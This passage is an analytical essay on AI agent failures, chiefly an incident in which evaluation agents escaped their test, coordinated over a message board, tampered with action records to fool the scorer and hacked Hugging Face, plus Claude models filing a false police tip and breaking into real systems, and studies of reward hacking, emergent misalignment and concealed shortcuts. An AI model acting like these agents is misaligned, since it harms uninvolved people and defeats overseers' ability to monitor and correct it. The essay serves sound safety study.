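The investigator removes the benefit of deletion. Making storage free tests whether the script and the classifier are acting to save money, and their behavior does not change. For the agent, the investigator makes the mismatch persist after deletion and states this in the error message. Its deletions fall from 64 to 4. An agent that deleted troublesome volumes only out of habit would have repeated the blocked command and then given up, and it would have kept deleting when there was nothing to gain.

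These results show that the agent deletes the volume to remove the mismatch. They do not show that its objective differs from what PocketOS wanted, because the agent may have believed, as it said afterwards, that the deletion would affect only staging. In the last row of the table, which tests this, the instructions state plainly which volume holds the live data, and deletions fall from 64 to 47. So about a quarter of the original deletions came from a wrong belief, like the route planner's wrong map, and clearer labels would prevent them. In the other 47 runs, the agent knew what the volume held and deleted it anyway. Those are goal-directed failures, and to prevent them PocketOS would need an agent with a different objective or a barrier the agent could not bypass.

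## The argument that the Hugging Face incident was only a program error

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Some commentators saw this as an ordinary software failure, and others as a large-scale goal-directed failure. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers both investigated, so much more is known about these agents than about the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

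### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security test with 898 tasks. Most tasks give an agent software with a known weakness, which it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, that proves the attack worked. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work. It also ran the test without the standing instructions and monitoring that its commercial products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The failure occurred in an evaluation rather than in deployment, although Hugging Face was a real company with no part in the test.

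About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

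The trouble began with impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's developers had included by accident because it is hard to know in advance whether an attacker can exploit a given weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

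Agents that were stuck asked others for help, and large groups began to look for ways to pass without solving their tasks. They tried to mislead the scoring program about how they had obtained their answers, including by tampering with records of their own actions, but found no general way to do it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, because many agents hoped to learn there how the scoring worked. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

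The case for calling all this a program error has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system is software running in a loop.
2. The harm came from human mistakes in setting up the test.
3. The remedy is ordinary engineering.
4. So nothing of a new kind happened.

The computer scientist Cal Newport comes closest to making the whole argument. Vivek Haldar, a software engineer, and Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on AI, each defend parts of it.

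### A program in a loop

Newport points out that a language model cannot break into anything until a harness runs it in a loop and carries out the actions the model suggests. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport at first also attributed the "swarm" of agents to the harness. Coding tools often keep prompts short by having one loop hand a step to a fresh loop, which does the work and returns the result. On 1 September, Newport added a correction explaining that OpenAI had launched many hundreds of separate loops that did little or none of this delegating.

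The correction weakens the argument. Programmers build communication into the harness of a planned swarm, but OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, and their harness had no step for contacting one another.

Several commenters compared the agents to older software, including the Morris worm, botnets (networks of hijacked computers that carry out an operator's commands) and port scanners (programs that check a computer for open network connections). One wrote that language models are more powerful than port scanners but work on the same principle.

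A port scanner, a botnet, the Morris worm and the Hugging Face incident might look much alike to someone watching the network, but they differ in where the harmful step came from. A port scanner checks the connections its user lists, a botnet carries out commands, and Morris himself anticipated the defence that his worm got round. Nobody at OpenAI had written an instruction to attack Hugging Face. The harness would have run almost any command, and the commands came from a model whose weights no programmer wrote.

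A failure is not goal-directed just because the system is a trained model. The clean-up classifier is also a trained model, and its failures are random. But a chess program can be entirely conventional software and still pursue a win. "Software in a loop" accurately describes all these systems, so we can't use it to determine which kind of failure occurred.

Salvaggio's *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026) accepts that training made the difference but rejects any talk of minds. It explains that developers reward a model for text that leads to answers they can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The model learns to produce the kinds of text that led to such answers before, including words like "perhaps" that introduce new possibilities. An agent with an impossible task keeps producing such suggestions, the harness acts on them, and one eventually leads to Hugging Face. Salvaggio also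 objects to the figure of 1,200 agents because it means one model run 1,200 times, and each run is another chance to catch a mistake or repeat it.

The objection about numbers is a good one, even though there were two models. The 700 agents that joined the attack did not make 700 independent choices, because copies of a model share its weaknesses, as copies of the missile program share a wrong letter, and these copies also read one another's messages. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, but some agents refused, including one that wrote "We won't" and called the attack "clearly unethical".

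Salvaggio's account of how the model produces text may also be right, but it is compatible with an account of what the text was for. Someone can describe every calculation a chess program makes and still say that it selects moves because they lead to a win.

Newport also compares chaining thousands of prompts together to a game of telephone, in which the system will almost certainly end up with a garbled version of the intended goal. That would be closer to random failure than to program error. Some agents did wander far from their tasks, and one noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. But garbling should send different agents in different directions, and most of these agents were working on the same problem of how to get past the scorer. They made progress on it over several days.

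### Mistakes in the set-up

The evidence of human error is strong. Salvaggio faults OpenAI for turning off the safety mechanisms, setting impossible tasks, and leaving the test environment connected to a service with internet access. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, adds basic lapses in monitoring. Newport blames "sloppiness" and cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident".

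OpenAI's account largely supports these critics. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI estimates that another monitoring system, which reads the reasoning its models write down, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

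The break-in would probably not have happened without these mistakes. They are faults in conventional systems and in the specification of the test, and to that extent the incident was a program error. But they explain only why the harm was possible. If OpenAI had left the clean-up script running in the same environment for a week, it would not have found the way out, because it does not search for one. A program taking random actions would hardly have done better, since getting out required combining several previously unknown flaws.

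A conventional program that cannot complete a task reports an error and stops, or repeats the same attempt. An impossible task leads to a break-in only if the system keeps looking for other ways to succeed. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to take part in the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and they reasoned for longer. Salvaggio writes that OpenAI gave the models "a task with no answer, and no way to quit". That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it explains the attack only if the models kept trying to pass.

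The missing safeguards are harder to assess. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Using the harness and standing instructions from its commercial products could reduce that tendency by a factor of more than 100. These experiments are preliminary, but they suggest that the same model behaves very differently when the prompt sets clearer limits. Similarly, models largely stopped sabotaging a shutdown script once their instructions gave the shutdown priority. A better specification might therefore have prevented most of the harm.

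The agents' instructions, however, told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and many agents wrote that it was out of scope. One acknowledged this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes two experts who disagree about the incident. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says of the system, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

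The blogger Scott Alexander accepts Woodward's point but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander (2026) lists the mitigating factors, including the missing safeguards and the possibly botched test environment, and agrees that in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told. He responds, "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips, and it too is doing what it was told.

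Haggstrom gives the same answer in *Going rogue* to Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor. Buckley had attributed the failure to the humans, who created a test that measured success by an objective, relaxed the controls and underestimated the model. Haggstrom accepts nearly all of this as a description of events, but points out that it would fit the paperclip disaster equally well.

The reply refutes the view that obedience rules out a goal-directed failure. The route planner that sends lorries down a footpath is also doing what its designers told it to do. But the comparison with the paperclip AI makes the agents seem slightly more obedient than they were, because the paperclip AI breaks no instruction, whereas the agents set aside a rule about which weakness to use.

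Alexander also explains where such a goal could come from. Some critics had argued that language models only predict text and so have no goals. *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development, had replied that this would change once companies also trained models to succeed at long tasks such as coding and hacking. A model rewarded for success would come to pursue it, sometimes in ways its developers did not intend.

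### A false belief about the scorer

When Newport and Alexander first wrote about the incident, they assumed that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found a different explanation. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted those flags and got perfect scores. But some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

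OpenAI calls this "a failed metagame", because the agents reasoned about the scoring in order to do better and gained nothing by it.

This is the hardest part of the two investigations to explain as a program error. No fault in the scorer sent the agents to Hugging Face, and the scorer was easier to satisfy than they supposed. If they had been following a fixed rule such as "submit the flag once you have it", they would have finished on the first night. Their actions make much more sense given the scoring they expected than given the scoring they faced. The simplest explanation is that they were trying to pass and believed that a correct flag was not enough.

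A reader commenting on Newport's second essay used Dennett's intentional stance to argue that describing the agents as having goals and beliefs both summarises a lot of complicated behaviour and helps predict what they will do. If the agents had not believed the scorer would look at their methods, we would not expect them to have done many of the things they did.

A false belief can also be a reason not to call a failure goal-directed, as when a route planner has a wrong map. If the agents had known how the scorer worked, most of them would have had little reason to enter Hugging Face's systems. But they could then have submitted flags obtained by cheating, and OpenAI would have badly overestimated what its models could do. The false belief explains why the harm spread so far, but with or without it, the agents' objective of getting a pass by any means was not what OpenAI wanted.

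"Getting a pass" is still too simple a description of the agents' goal. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own attempts, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. One of them still had a very large budget left, but it noted that its own chances might already be close to nothing and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks.

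The agents also picked up goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, along with reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. The paperclip story, in which an AI has a single fixed goal, does not describe this mixture of behaviours.

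### Imitation, persistence and the limits of the evidence

Much of the evidence for these goals and beliefs comes from the agents' written reasoning. Newport warns that such text can be misleading. Studies have found that models sometimes give plausible reasoning unrelated to how they reached their answer. Models are also trained on many stories about AI getting out of control, and may reproduce the style. It is probably unwise to infer that an agent was excited because it wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board.

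The argument that the agents had a belief about the scorer is based on their actions, however. They had correct flags, kept working for days and broke into another company's systems. Phrases borrowed from science fiction could have affected the style of their commentary, but could not have made the attack work.

Imitation may also explain some of what the agents did, since a model's training text contains plenty of advice from human hackers. But the agents used flaws that nobody had previously reported, so they were doing more than repeating known attacks.

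Training for persistence is a more serious rival explanation. Readers of Newport's essay pointed out that OpenAI had described training the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Its coordination was therefore less surprising than it first seemed. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that agents had increasingly tested the limits of their environment, and that training had rewarded some of this. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained far more control over the system than OpenAI had intended, changed the time and received the reward.

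OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in an earlier model, which it had trained to keep working for long periods without giving up. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026) reports that when this model reached the limits of its test environment, it tried to get past them. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains such behaviour in general terms, saying that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers explicitly train them not to.

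With this history, the research model could have learned a routine of probing its surroundings whenever it got stuck and leaving notes where other agents might read them. That would explain much of what happened in July. It explains less well why agents that had the correct flag held it back, because they were no longer stuck on finding the answer and were responding to an idea of what would count as a pass. An explanation based on training also does not rule out goals, since rewarding a model for getting past obstacles is one of the more obvious ways to produce a system that pursues goals flexibly.

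The investigation has serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that their AI agents sometimes misled them deliberately.

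The tools sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, but the researchers had no time to check these results carefully, so the figures could be quite inaccurate. The finding that agents held a mistaken belief about scoring is more certain, because the belief appears in their own messages and because OpenAI, which knows what its scorer checks, describes the same mistake.

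Even this evidence is incomplete. Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, and they could not establish why many agents stopped running at the same time early on 12 July. They also could not test whether fresh copies of the research model would still carry out the attack if told how the scoring really worked, because OpenAI had shut the model down.

### Ordinary repairs

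Haldar advises examining the harness before turning to alignment for an explanation. Engineers should store the record of an agent's actions where the agent cannot change it and routinely monitor network traffic from test environments. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, tells Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world.

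These are good remedies, but they would protect Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do, so we can learn little about the cause from them. A break-in that better security would have prevented can still be goal-directed.

The repairs that OpenAI did carry out are more informative. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy activity by agents brought down an internal service, and engineers discovered that somebody had taken control of it. Over the next two days they blocked the routes they knew about, withdrew a shared password and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the agents' message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet by a different route.

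When Knight and Leveson corrected a fault in one of their programs, the failures it had caused stopped. After OpenAI's engineers closed the routes they had found, however, the same behaviour returned through others, as one would expect of a goal-directed failure. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier message board. The model may therefore have learned to look for a message board, although it still had to find a new way to make one.

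An unnamed OpenAI employee told *Time* that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". The interview is quoted in a discussion of *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace during cybersecurity*. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that better infrastructure will not be enough as models improve, and that developers will have to change the training that produces such behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks nobody yet knows how to do that.

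OpenAI's plans go beyond ordinary engineering. Besides stronger barriers and more monitoring, the company is adding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It also wants to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. An engineer can predict exactly what reversing a comparison in a script will do, but nobody can say in advance how far this training will carry over to situations it did not include.

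Each premise is partly true, but together they do not support the conclusion. Newport writes that "nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened". Alexander agrees that the incident was not conceptually new, but says this is only because people had been predicting this sort of misalignment for years. A goal-directed failure can be unsurprising. The modest damage does not show that the incident was only a program error either. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander compares people who find the modest damage reassuring to a patient who learns of an early cancer, notices only a mild cough and decides that the disease cannot be so bad.

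### Hollander's six cases

Yoav Hollander takes a position between Newport's and Alexander's. On 9 July, before the incident was public, Hollander argued on the Foretellix blog that bugs and misalignment overlap but that neither includes the other. A medical AI that misses a rare disease because its training never covered it has a bug but is not misaligned. Hollander calls misalignment "bug-like" when engineers can find it by systematic testing and then fix it, often by improving the specification.

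The argument proceeds through six cases, all about an imagined medical AI that diagnoses patients, manages their treatment and calls in a doctor when necessary:

1. The system marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this improves its score, and nobody ever said that it shouldn't. Engineers can add the missing requirement.
2. The system is careful when a doctor is watching and careless otherwise. In training, the cases with a doctor present were also the severe ones, so it learned to respond to the doctor instead of the severity. Testing it on severe cases with no doctor would expose the problem.
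3. The system prescribes an expensive treatment because its reward favours this, and gives a reasonable medical justification that it "means", like a clinician who has come to believe that the more lucrative treatment is the better one.
4. The system knows that cutting corners breaks its rules and does it anyway for the reward, without hiding it.
5. The system cuts corners and hides this, but only where it expects someone to check. Testers can catch it by trying many unusual situations that it had no reason to prepare for.
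6. The system has a hidden objective that lasts from one task to the next. It recognises when people are testing it and adapts to the tests, and it may even corrupt them, perhaps with the help of other agents.

Hollander considers the first five cases bug-like, but not the last, strategic deception, because a test loses its value when the system changes its behaviour to suit the test. Even the hiding in case 5 becomes hard to detect if the system always behaves well when it thinks someone is evaluating it.

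Fixing the bug-like cases still helps with deception. When testers of an ordinary system stop finding new faults, either the remaining risk is acceptable or their methods have stopped working. With a capable AI, there is a third possibility, that the system is adapting to the tests. The more ordinary faults engineers have removed, the easier it is to tell these explanations apart. Hollander thinks strategic deception has to develop in stages, so engineers can also check saved versions of the system for a gap between its behaviour in tests and elsewhere that appeared and then grew. Hollander is fairly confident that bugs and misalignment overlap, but much less confident that testing methods can deal with deception.

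The agents in July fit case 4 well, since many wrote that the attack was out of scope but carried on. They also fit case 5, because they tried to fool an automated scorer, while Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. They came close to strategic deception in one respect, because hundreds of them worked together to corrupt the test, but they did not pretend to behave well during it. They knew they were being tested, cheated anyway, and wrote down their reasons where OpenAI could read them.

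Much of the incident was therefore bug-like in Hollander's sense. Testers who deliberately included impossible tasks might have found the behaviour earlier, and the specification lacked a requirement to stop when a task has no solution. But "bug-like" describes how engineers can find and fix a failure, so a bug-like failure can also be goal-directed. The failure of the medical system that knowingly cuts corners is both if the system would look for another short cut once engineers blocked the first.

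## What a single failure shows

On the night of 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a made-up tip on a police website about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case." The supposed witness recalled seeing a person near the scene who matched the description, and asked the police to get in touch.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case along with others in which Claude models ran commands on outside servers, bypassed access restrictions or submitted forms they should not have submitted. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

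One event is enough to prove that something can happen. The tip sent that night proves that this model, with these instructions, can send the police false evidence. It doesn't show how often the model would do it or why.

The instructions are the best clue to the cause. Anthropic had given Claude the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The accompanying rules, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), barred it from logging in or opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data and making destructive submissions. No rule covered forms in general, which makes this a missing requirement and therefore a program error.

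The model may even have been following the rules it had. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Claude left the name and contact fields empty, although its message asked the police to reply. The message also mentioned a description of the suspect that wasn't on the page. This reads more like filler than an attempt to mislead detectives. Anthropic also says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content", but warns that further analysis may change this view.

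Anthropic calls most of the other cases "persistence", meaning that Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Nothing blocked Claude Haiku 4.5 in Philadelphia, so persistence does not explain the tip. Counting all these cases as one kind of misbehaviour would combine failures that probably have different causes.

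### From one failure to a rate

To estimate how often a system fails, one needs the number of runs as well as the number of failures. A simple method starts from a uniform prior, which means treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before seeing any runs. Each possible rate then gets a weight according to how well it predicts the results. A rate p would produce 1,000 harmless runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^1000, so a long harmless record leaves high rates with almost no weight. For k failures in n independent runs, the weighted average is

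expected rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next run will fail as (failures + 1)/(runs + 2). With no failures in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent. With one failure, it is 2/1,002, or about 0.2 per cent. At that rate, a system used 100,000 times a day would be expected to fail about 200 times daily.

That figure is very uncertain. After one failure in 1,000 runs, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate lies between about 0.02 and 0.56 per cent, or 24 to 560 failures a day. The figure also depends on the starting assumption. An engineer who had already watched 9,998 harmless runs of the same kind would put the rate at about 0.018 per cent after the failure, or 18 a day. For both engineers, though, the estimate after the first failure is twice what it would have been if that run had been harmless.

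This method cannot be applied to the Philadelphia tip, because the published accounts do not give the number of comparable runs. When that number is known, even a small test can be informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The formula gives 10/45, or 22 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 12 to 35 per cent. This rate is specific to that exercise and its conditions, so it should not be used to predict how often the same model would take such actions when answering emails.

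The failure rate can vary greatly depending on which runs are counted. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, comprising seven runs, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 481 million transcripts, the records of individual runs, found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of one run in 69 million. But most of those runs showed no sign of internet access. An earlier scan had covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have got online during a security test. It found six of the seven runs, a rate of one in 23,500. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time.

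The figure of one in 69 million is the rate across a very mixed collection of runs. For someone about to put Claude Mythos 5 into a similar situation, the 80 per cent figure is the right one to use.

### How failures reach the news

Newspaper readers hear about an AI agent's failures but hardly ever about the rest of its runs. If a company runs an agent 100,000 times a day, and one run in a million fails in a way that makes the news, there will be a story every ten days on average. If the company makes the agent ten times safer and runs it ten times as often, stories will appear at the same rate.

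How someone came across a failure therefore affects what they can infer from it. Imagine that one model in a hundred has a serious defect that makes it fail in a fifth of its runs, while the others fail once in 1,000. A tester picks a model, runs it once, and it fails. The probability that it has the defect is now

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001)

or about 67 per cent, up from 1 per cent. But if that failure is the only one in 1,000 runs, the defect is practically ruled out, since a defective model would have failed about 200 times. The transcript of the failed run could be identical in both cases.

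Some failures also go unreported. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. A more convincing tip might have wasted some hours of a detective's time without anyone connecting it to a language model. Published cases can therefore make failures seem more common than they are, because successful runs are not news, or less common, because some failures go unnoticed.

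*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes the analysis of one incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from the search for patterns across many. A large collection of reports may well show that certain causes keep recurring, but it can't show how often agents fail, because nobody files a report on a run that went well.

Failures that look similar in reports can also have different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. One began with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign, but a coarse classification would list both as collisions with similar injuries.

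### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, such as its training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and "cognitive errors", meaning visible flaws in how it takes in information, interprets it, chooses and acts. They use the term without assuming that the agent has anything like a human mind. All three may have contributed in Philadelphia. Training produced a model that fills in forms readily, the task sent it to a random page with a live form, and the model either failed to register what the page was for or registered it and carried on.

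To find out which, an investigator would need the full activity log, including the page as the model received it and any reasoning it wrote. If the log shows that the words "unsolved homicide" never reached the model, better judgement would not have helped. The investigator would also need the exact model version, settings such as temperature, and enough access to run the task again. Records from the website would show what the form accepted and whether it returned an error.

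Public databases of AI incidents hold few of these records. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's similar database take their cases from news articles. The companies have the logs but may not keep them for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days. The tip came from Anthropic's own test, and its record survived. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, the log would normally have been deleted six weeks before anyone looked.

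Without such records, even a well-publicised failure can remain ambiguous. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. A clearer boundary between emails and commands would fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

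A complete transcript can mislead too. On 30 July, Anthropic described three break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. The test instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that view, after restarting Claude Mythos 5 from points within the transcript with the evidence edited. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", a tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

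A single run can also be too reassuring. In one of the other incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target systems as real, but it continued the attack in most reruns from that transcript.

### From one task to another

Copies of a language model share the same weights, just as copies of a program share the same faults, so one copy's failure on a task is evidence that other copies may fail on it too. In one of the break-ins, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which happened to have the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

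The wrong letter in the student's missile program affected one calculation, and nobody would have taken it as a sign that the program, or another by the same student, was likely to fail at an unrelated task. But a language model uses largely the same weights to write code, give advice and fill in forms, so a change that affects one of these may affect the others.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the security holes. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions, fixed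 in advance, about 6 per cent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. That copy showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour. The misbehaviour evidently had something to do with giving insecure code to people who had not asked for it, rather than just with writing bad code.

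Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reports a similar effect with reward hacking. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments that rewarded those cheats. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways no one had trained it to. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* lists hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools. When researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

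Context mattered here too. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated at nearly every opportunity, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

These experiments show that a narrow lesson can have broad effects. They give much weaker support for inferring a general defect from one observed failure. Betley and Anthropic's researchers introduced the cause deliberately and measured its effects, whereas the Philadelphia case has one effect and several possible causes. If Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the police form as an exercise, its false tip may be closer to the insecure code written for a class than to the code slipped to an unsuspecting user. Anthropic could find out by testing the same model for deception on tasks that don't involve forms.

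There is some evidence of this kind for the break-ins. Anthropic had already seen biased reasoning in a business simulation, where Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical, though that was a different model and the task involved no hacking. Even so, Anthropic thinks behaviour as serious as the break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises.

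### From one agent to another

A failure can also spread between agents that can see one another's work. Sumer Vaid tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test. To stay honest, an agent had to write a correct solution and accept failing that test, or point out that the test was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

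Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's earlier code and labelled it accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty and there was nobody to copy, 133 of 408 agents cheated, or 33 per cent. A further experiment showed that the increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, or 44 per cent.

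One sentence raised the rate from 7 to 44 per cent without any change to the model. A failure rate applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, so a company that rewrites the instructions needs to measure the rate again.

Agents also copied each other's cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing the cheat rejected did little to prevent copying, and agents that had started cheating this way also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

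This makes the estimate of 200 failures a day less useful. The average may be right even if the failures arrive together, with none for weeks and then thousands in an afternoon. A safeguard that can handle 200 separate failures a day may be useless against thousands at once, and a test that runs each agent alone will not reveal the danger. The offence in Vaid's experiments was minor, and an agent that copies a teammate's trick with a faulty test would not necessarily copy a crime. But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave their peers' participation as a reason to join in.

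### Whether a repair removes the cause

When an engineer corrects the fault in a conventional program, the failures stop. In a trained model, the visible failures may stop even though their cause remains.

Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often. Anyone judging the training by that reasoning would have reported a great improvement, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty had partly taught the model not to mention them, and Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

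In Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, ordinary safety training on chat-like requests made the cheating model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested the model only in conversations would have thought the training had fixed the problem.

After the break-ins, Anthropic searched the training of Claude Mythos 5 for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, acted harmfully in the rebuilt tests about 30 per cent of the time, down from 80. This is progress, probably due in part to additional alignment training, but it is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

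People can sometimes repair a model without understanding why it failed. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI could only suggest a possible cause, a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. The company fixed the problem by withdrawing the update, though the cause remained uncertain.

Anthropic's first remedies for the events of July were similar. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that, in tests, blocked every case it had described. These barriers would prevent another false tip, whatever caused the first one. But they don't change the model, and blocking known cases is only modest evidence that the tools would block cases nobody has thought of. Anthropic is also changing its training, but concedes that training alone is not yet enough.

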